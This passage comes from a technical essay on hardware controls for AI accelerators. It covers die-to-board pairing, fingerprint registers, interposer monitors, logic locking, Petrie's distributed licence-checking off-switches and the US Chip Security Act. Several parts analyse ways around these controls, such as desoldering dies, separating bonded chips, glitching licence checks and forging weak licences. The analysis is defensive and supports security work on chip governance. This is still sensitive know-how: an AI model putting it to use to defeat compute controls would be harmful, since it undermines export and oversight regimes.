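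Whichever kind of lock the maker chooses, Platform Secure Boot checks only signatures, so a genuine copy of the firmware would in principle pass on a different board, as long as it could operate that board's other components. Giving each board its own signing key would not prevent this, since the signed firmware could still be copied. Recognising a particular guarantee processor requires a fresh challenge each time, which an activation lock in the die can provide.

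Self-encrypting disk drives come closer to true pairing. Dell describes drives whose unlocking password ties them to the server and storage controller they came from, so another server cannot read their data. The drive's own security electronics enforce this. As with encrypted model weights, though, this protects only the data.

A lock set at first startup does not bind dies that are diverted before they ever start on a governed board, so an accelerator maker would have to lock each die before it left a trusted factory. Makers may also leave the feature off. IOActive tested computers from several makers, including Acer, Lenovo and Huawei, and found it enabled on almost none. Acer replied that the feature was optional, and Lenovo that it had become standard on its consumer laptops only in 2022. IOActive tested mainly laptops, so the results do not show how common the feature is in servers,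 but an authorizer would want to read the fuses instead of relying on a product description.

The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the die must contain | What it prevents | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Nothing, though a readable serial number helps | Unnoticed swaps, if someone checks | An entry linking the die to its board |
| Board-side check | Variation that the board can measure | Use of another die on the governed board | A stored fingerprint that can identify the die |
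| Die-side check | Permanent memory for a key, and circuits that check before the die starts | Use on boards outside the permitted group | The restriction itself |

A bare photonic die like Heidelberg's meets only the first two requirements. So does a digital die whose maker left out the permanent memory or the checking circuits.

### Tracing a recovered die

Records and fingerprints also help inspectors trace a die found on an ungoverned board. Inspectors can read its serial number, if it has one, or measure its fingerprint on a test bench. They then search the register for the board it came from and the owner responsible for that board.

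Few other clues would identify a used die's previous owner. ServeTheHome points out that a processor with blown fuses looks the same as one without, and that the trade keeps no record of where a used processor has been. Ahmed and colleagues report that chips taken from old systems and resold as new usually perform worse and fail sooner. Such wear may show that a die was used before, but not who owned it.

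Searching a register requires a stricter match than checking one die against one board, because every entry is another chance of a false match. With the invented fingerprint described earlier and a register of 100,000 dies, a threshold of 96 bits would produce about four false matches on average. At a stricter threshold of 80 bits, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000. Inspectors can use a stricter threshold because they can hold the temperature steady, average many readings and spend an hour on a single die, whereas a board has to check its die at every start.

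The register would be small, since 256-bit fingerprints for a million dies would take up 32 megabytes. It would have to be outside the owners' control, and it would be most useful if the first entry came from the factory's wafer tests, because a die that disappeared before assembly could then be traced to a customer's order. In the Huawei case, such a record might have connected a die found in an Ascend processor directly to Sophgo's order. Photonic dies may be harder to include this early, since some makers can measure them fully only after attaching the fibres and electronics.

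Inspectors can trace a diverted die only if they obtain it. If they had a 1 per cent chance of obtaining each one (another invented figure), a company that diverted 100 dies would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one traced back to it. For ten dies, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Heat and handling during removal might also change some readings, so the maker should test whether fingerprints survive desoldering.

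An owner whose die is found elsewhere can claim that someone stole it. Requiring owners to report missing dies within a few days would make that excuse harder to use. If the guarantee processor signs and dates each fingerprint check, the last successful check also shows the earliest time the die could have left the board.

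## Adding security to the die or its package

AMD's Platform Secure Boot still works after the processor is removed from its board because the circuits that enforce it are inside the processor. An accelerator maker can get the same effect in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they change the compute die. It can leave the die unchanged and put the security in another piece of silicon in the package, lock some of the die's own circuits, or spread thousands of licence checks throughout the die's circuits.

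### An interposer that checks all traffic

The interposer under the dies in a package usually contains only wiring, but an active interposer also contains transistors. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) uses an active interposer to build a secure system from dies that may have been sabotaged. The fastest dies come from outside factories that a buyer may not trust, but a trusted factory with older equipment can still make the interposer, and every message between dies has to pass through it.

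*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) develops the design further. It connects 64 small Arm processor cores, on four dies, to four memory dies. Access to the memory works like this:

1. A core sends a request to read or write. The interposer adds the core's identity number, which is part of the interposer's own wiring, so one core cannot pose as another.
2. A monitor in front of the memory die compares the request with a list of policies. Each policy names a core, a range of addresses, and whether the core may read, write or both.
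3. If the core wants to write, the monitor can also check the data, for example to keep a secret key from leaking.
4. The monitor passes on the requests that a policy allows. It drops all others and returns a generic error message.

The monitors block requests by default, which would suit a licensing rule. A small trusted processor in the interposer loads their policies, and a version built to enforce licensing could require a valid licence first. Without one, the monitors would have no policies and would block every request. An accelerator die could still work on data already in its own memory, but it could not fetch more.

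The security features raised power consumption by 13 per cent and circuit area by 9 per cent, and made the slowest signal path 1 per cent slower. They needed no extra silicon because the interposer had unused space. In the 2019 version, designed for a finer process, the slowest path was 20 per cent slower and power consumption rose by 14 per cent. All these figures come from design software, because Nabeel and colleagues did not manufacture the system.

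The figures may not apply to an AI accelerator either. The whole 64-core system uses about 0.3 watts. Its clock runs at roughly 100 megahertz and a core moves 4 bytes at a time, so each monitor handles at most about 0.4 billion bytes a second, compared with 3,000 billion for an H100's memory.

A monitor also enforces only the rules its designers thought of. In *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021) found that one malicious die could receive secret data from another at up to 4.22 million bits a second by observing the routine messages that keep the cores' copies of shared data consistent. The requests are legal, so the earlier interposer would have let them through. Their own interposer checks these messages too, and slowed the simulated system by about 4 per cent.

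For governance, the larger gap is in the threat model. Nabeel and colleagues distrust the dies but trust whoever assembles and runs the system, and they exclude physical attacks by users. A guarantee processor has to guard against a dishonest owner, even if the dies are trustworthy. Nabeel and colleagues' scheme prevents a bad die from harming the system, but it doesn't stop an owner from removing a good die from the interposer and using it on another one.

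### Photonic dies and their control chips

A photonic processor already needs a companion chip, which is a natural place for security features. In a package like Lightelligence's, a designer could add a root of trust and a licence check to the control electronics without changing the photonic die.

Without a licence, the control chip would not drive the modulators. Light could still enter through the fibres, but the die would do no useful arithmetic with it. Moving the whole package to a new board would move the licence check too. The photonic die would need to have no other electrical connections, including leftover test contacts, through which new electronics could drive it directly.

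This costs little because the control chip is an ordinary electronic chip. The licence-checking circuit in Petrie's off-switch design has about 40,000 transistors, or 10,000 logic gates. On a 65-nanometre process, where a gate takes up very roughly 2 square micrometres, one circuit would occupy about 0.02 square millimetres, and a hundred copies about 2 square millimetres.

The Heidelberg machine could not use this approach in its present form. Its converters and amplifiers are in separate units, so its maker would first have to move them into the package.

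### Solder and copper bonds

The photonic die in such a package still holds no secret, so the package's security depends on the bond between that die and the control chip. If someone can separate the die intact, the reproducible-inputs argument applies again.

Many packages join dies with tiny solder joints called microbumps. In the 2020 interposer design, they are 10 micrometres apart, so a square millimetre can hold 10,000 of them. The usual tin-based solders melt at a little over 200 degrees Celsius, which the dies already withstood when the factory joined them. Separating the dies is still as delicate as extracting any bare die, and in very small joints much of the tin may have turned into compounds that melt at far higher temperatures.

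In hybrid bonding, the factory presses two very flat dies together so that their copper contacts and the insulation around them fuse. The bond contains no solder to melt, and the circuits would fail well below copper's melting point of 1,085 °C. Anyone who wanted the photonic die would have to grind or etch away the control chip without damaging the layer underneath, then attach new electronics to contacts a few micrometres apart. The workshops that convert gaming cards could not do this work, which requires a chip factory or a well-equipped laboratory.

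An attacker would have to pay to break the bond on every die. If an accelerator costs $10,000, the invented price used earlier, separation costs $2,000, and one die in five survives, each usable photonic die would cost $60,000, not counting its new electronics. These numbers are guesses, and a maker would need to measure the survival rate by trying to separate its own rejected packages. A packager can also make a bond easy to undo, as in the alleged use of weak solder on memory destined for China.

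If the bond were strong, attackers would target the control chip instead. They might try to disrupt its licence check with a well-timed electrical pulse, which would not require breaking the bond.

A security chip can also share a die's package without controlling the die. In 2014 the US defence research agency DARPA announced SHIELD, a programme to develop a "dielet" for detecting counterfeit electronics. The specification called for a piece of silicon a tenth of a millimetre wide that cost less than a cent and contained an encryption engine and tamper sensors. A maker would put it in a chip's package, and an inspector would power and read it with a probe. The dielet was to have no electrical connection to the chip beside it, so it could not stop the chip from running, but it could help inspectors trace a package that someone had moved to another board.

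### Dies that start locked

Chip designers have their own reasons to control dies after manufacture, such as preventing a factory from making and selling extra copies of a design. They can do this with logic locking, which adds circuits that make the chip give wrong results until it receives a secret key. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) explains that the key can be a set of extra inputs to the chip's logic. Alternatively, the chip can start in a group of useless states and leave them only after it receives the right sequence of inputs.

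Active hardware metering makes the lock different for each chip. Each chip generates its own identifier, preferably from a PUF, and only the designer can work out the matching key. The factory has to request a key for every chip it makes, so the designer can count the chips. Azar, Farahmand and colleagues (2019) point out in *COMA* that a factory could still obtain extra keys by overstating how many chips failed testing.

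If the factory unlocks a die permanently, the die will work on any board it is moved to. Requiring the guarantee processor to supply the key at every start would leave a removed die locked on a new board. But the key in most metering schemes never changes, so an owner who recorded it on the original board could supply it again on the new one, much as with firmware. Metering also would not have stopped Huawei, which designed the diverted dies and would have held the keys.

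The security record of logic locking is mixed. Tan and colleagues organised a contest in 2019 in which research teams spent about three months attacking locked circuits. Two teams recovered every key bit of an older scheme on all three main test circuits. No team fully recovered the keys of the two newer schemes. Many contestants were students with other work to do, so this failure is weaker evidence of the newer schemes' strength than it may seem.

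More recent results are less encouraging. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks broke several state-of-the-art locking schemes with little computing effort, and concludes that locking needs to be based on proper cryptography. The paper proposes a scheme that meets this requirement. The standard attacks tested did not find its key within three days, though independent teams have yet to confirm this.

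Locking is also weaker on AI accelerators because neural networks often tolerate small errors. Some newer locking schemes resist attack by corrupting very few results, and several contestants argued that a partly recovered key would therefore give a nearly correct circuit. Tan and colleagues reply that whether such a circuit is good enough depends on the application. An AI accelerator that was occasionally wrong could still be useful to an attacker, so a lock meant for governance should make the results useless until the die has the whole key.

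### A neighbouring chip that holds the key

COMA addresses the problem of the unchanging key. It pairs a locked die from an untrusted factory with a small trusted chip in the same package, and the trusted chip stores the unlocking key. Each start works like this:

1. The locked die derives a secret key of its own from a PUF. The trusted chip obtains that key using public-key cryptography.
2. The trusted chip generates a random number and sends it to the die in encrypted form.
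3. It reads the unlocking key in segments. A switching network, set by the random number, reorders the bits of each segment and inverts some of them. The chip then encrypts the result and sends it.
4. The die decrypts each segment, reverses the scrambling with a matching network, and assembles the key that unlocks its circuits.

Each start uses a new random number, so messages recorded during an earlier start are useless. The die also needs no protected permanent memory, which adds manufacturing steps and which some factories cannot make. Azar and colleagues report that their system uses 14 per cent less area than earlier key-management designs.

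A die separated from the trusted chip would be locked. A governed version could require the trusted chip to hold a valid licence before releasing the key. A second version of COMA keeps the key on a remote server and could let an authorizer unlock each die directly, but the die would then need a working connection every time it started.

The messages change from one start to the next, but the key that reaches the locked circuits stays the same. If all dies of a design share that key, a leak could affect them all, depending on how well the die can distinguish a genuine trusted chip from an imitation. COMA also requires the die to contain a PUF, a decryption engine, the switching network and the lock itself, so it can't be added to a finished die.

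A maker prepared to change the die that much could also put the controller on it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee et al., 2025) describes CITADEL, an on-die security subsystem with its own small processor. CITADEL can hold the chip's other blocks in reset even after the main processor has tried to start them. Replacing a reset signal inside the die would require altering the silicon, whereas on a board it only requires connecting a new wire. CITADEL also gives each chip an identity, using six logic gates per bit, or about 1,500 gates for 256 bits.

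### Off-switches throughout the die

Petrie's off-switch design goes furthest in adding security to the die. An attacker would have only one target if the die had a single licence check, so the design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right, and stops doing it when its licence expires.

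Each block uses the same exchange of nonce and signed licence as the guarantee processor described earlier, and keeps its own usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation. Unlike the guarantee processor, the block does all of this on the die. The board only carries messages, so replacing the board gives the owner no advantage. The blocks hold the authorizer's public key in their fixed wiring and contain no secrets.

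Petrie estimates that ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's area. A compact circuit for verifying signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. The share of the area is the same if the blocks are about as densely packed as the rest of the chip. The estimate leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences to and from the blocks.

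The figures for the amount of data are less consistent. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces takes about 10 kilobytes, but 128-bit nonces would total 16 kilobytes for a thousand blocks and 160 kilobytes for ten thousand. Either file would be tiny, though the operator of a data centre deliberately isolated from outside networks may object to sending out any random-looking data.

The design's strength comes from the number of blocks. If an attacker had to disable every block, and each attempt had a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding without harming the chip, 37 per cent of chips with a thousand blocks would survive. With ten thousand blocks, only about one in 22,000 would. Petrie adds that the transistors on leading chips are smaller than the finest detail that the most common circuit-editing tools can alter. Petrie also suggests placing the security circuits right beside the ones they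 control, so that a mistake damages both.

That calculation assumes independent failures. A flaw in the shared design, or a stolen signing key, would defeat all the blocks together. A path through the chip that avoided them would make them irrelevant, so Petrie wants auditors to inspect the layout for such paths. The paper also recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip:

- Blocks that count their licences in permanent memory don't need random numbers. Daily licences for five years would use up about 2,000 one-time bits.
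- Blocks with a secret key shared with the authorizer would still work if quantum computers broke today's public-key signatures.
- Some blocks could do without cryptography. Each would store 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to state the 50 bits that the nonce asked for.

Petrie calculates that, after 100 licences had revealed half the bits of a block of this last kind, an attacker making one guess a second would need about a year to forge a licence. This looks too optimistic. If the attacker could request a new nonce for each guess, each bit would have a three-in-four chance of being right and the whole licence a (3/4)⁵⁰ chance, so a forgery would take about 20 days on average. Doubling both the stored bits and the bits per licence would raise this to roughly 100,000 years, so the weakness is easy to fix.

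The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state openly attacking its own chips is a more ambitious case. The paper reports no manufactured chip or simulation, and Ansari's review found no working prototype of any kind of on-chip metering.

With off-switches on the die, a guarantee processor would no longer have to stop the accelerator, but it could still monitor it. For licences checked by firmware, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authorizer could issue new ones only after auditors receive evidence that the accelerator has followed the rules. The guarantee processor could sign that evidence together with the nonces. A die on an ungoverned board would have no guarantee processor to sign its evidence, so its allowance would run out. The guarantee processor would need to confirm that the nonces came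 from the accelerator beside it, or an owner could use its signature to get licences for a die elsewhere.

### Which dies can hold such circuits

Any die with ordinary digital transistors can hold a licence check. That includes every start-up's digital accelerator and most analog in-memory chips, whose memory cells sit among or above conventional circuits. IBM, for example, made its 64-core analog chip on a 14-nanometre process and put digital logic on the same die. The converters at the edge of each crossbar would be a good place for licence-checking blocks, because every result must pass through a converter to leave the crossbar.

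How many blocks fit on a die depends on its manufacturing process. An H100 has room for ten thousand because its transistors are so small. At 65 nanometres, ten thousand blocks would take up about 200 square millimetres, the area of a fairly large chip, so a die made on an older process could fit only tens or hundreds and would lose much of the protection that comes from redundancy.

Most photonic dies cannot hold a licence check because they have no transistors. The usual silicon photonics processes make light channels, heaters, modulators and photodiodes but not transistors, and dies of silicon nitride or lithium niobate also lack them. A few manufacturers, including GlobalFoundries and the German research institute IHP, offer processes that combine transistors with photonic parts. A designer using any other process would have to put the licence check in a bonded control chip.

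### Security on the die or on a separate chip

On-die control has practical advantages over a guarantee processor held to the accelerator by an enclosure. The die needs no battery, no mesh under the cooler and no explosive response that a false alarm could trigger. Technicians can replace a broken board without anyone's permission. Dies stolen on their way to the packaging company still contain the licence check.

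*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that using one chip both to run AI and to verify what it runs forces a compromise. To improve security, the chipmaker may have to delay or replace the whole AI chip, or change its supply chain, and it has commercial reasons to refuse. One security expert interviewed for the paper called it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. A separate verification chip can have its own designers, factory and schedule.

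Petrie and Aarne add that security circuits spread deep inside an accelerator are hard for outsiders to audit and to transfer to other accelerators. They suggest confining the guarantee logic to dedicated blocks with a published design. Petrie's scattered blocks could meet that condition, since each is small and many are identical, but auditors would also have to check how all of them connect to a proprietary chip.

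*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also quotes an expert who said that whenever researchers had obtained a hardware security module, a device that guards cryptographic keys, they had broken it. That is a sweeping claim, and Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the best current models. But if it is even partly true, it counts against separate chips in enclosures at least as much as against on-die security, because those enclosures are modelled on hardware security modules.

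The case for on-die security is stronger for a company that has not yet made its chip in volume, because it has no old dies to secure and adding a licence check costs far less before the design is final. On-die security cannot be added to dies that already exist.

### How long integration would take

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is the sum of two periods. Adding the hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. Once the new generation goes on sale, the old one would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. The first figure is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The second would be longer if computing power grew more slowly than it has so far.

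If the manufacturer began serious work in January 2027, governed accelerators would displace the others between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. Integrated hardware will arrive too late for most of that construction. The older accelerators would also still run after they stopped being competitive, and a state that had kept a large stock could use them for anything short of frontier work.

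A young company would face the first delay but perhaps not the second. If its first widely sold chip already had the licence check, there would be no older generation to displace.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia opposes any such control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should contain no kill switches or backdoors. He argued that such features would give hackers a single point of failure to attack and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found security flaws.

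Petrie's design addresses part of this. Anyone could inspect the plans, so it is not a secret backdoor, and one of its stated aims is to prevent the blocks from leaking data or altering results. A hacker who stole the authorizer's signing key could free chips from control but not disable them, because the key can only grant permission to run.

Other parts of the objection still hold. Petrie concedes that faulty security blocks could stop legitimate work. All the chips would be disabled if every copy of the key were destroyed or if the authorizer refused to sign. It makes little difference to a customer whether a chip stops because of a signal or because a licence has expired, so a foreign buyer would be right to treat either as a kill switch that someone else controls.

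Sharing control with that buyer's government would address the problem more directly than any change to the circuits. However, if new licences required signatures from both the exporting and importing countries, either could stop the chips by refusing to sign, while if one signature were enough, either could keep them running. The choice between these rules is political, and the hardware can enforce either one.

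### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, says the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea says the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or a remote shut-off, and that their existing security practices can count toward compliance.

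The committee's text supports the looser reading. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal experience, quotes it at length. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site are one option. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give an owner time to hide that chips are missing.

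In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is about tracking, so it does not show that Nvidia would accept an off-switch.

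The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

If the bill passes, its effect on removed dies will depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. A location signal that relied on a key in the GPU could continue from a new board if the new owner connected it to a network. A separate chip on the board would keep transmitting the old location after the GPU was removed, and an auditor who counted boards without checking what was on them would not notice that the GPU was missing.
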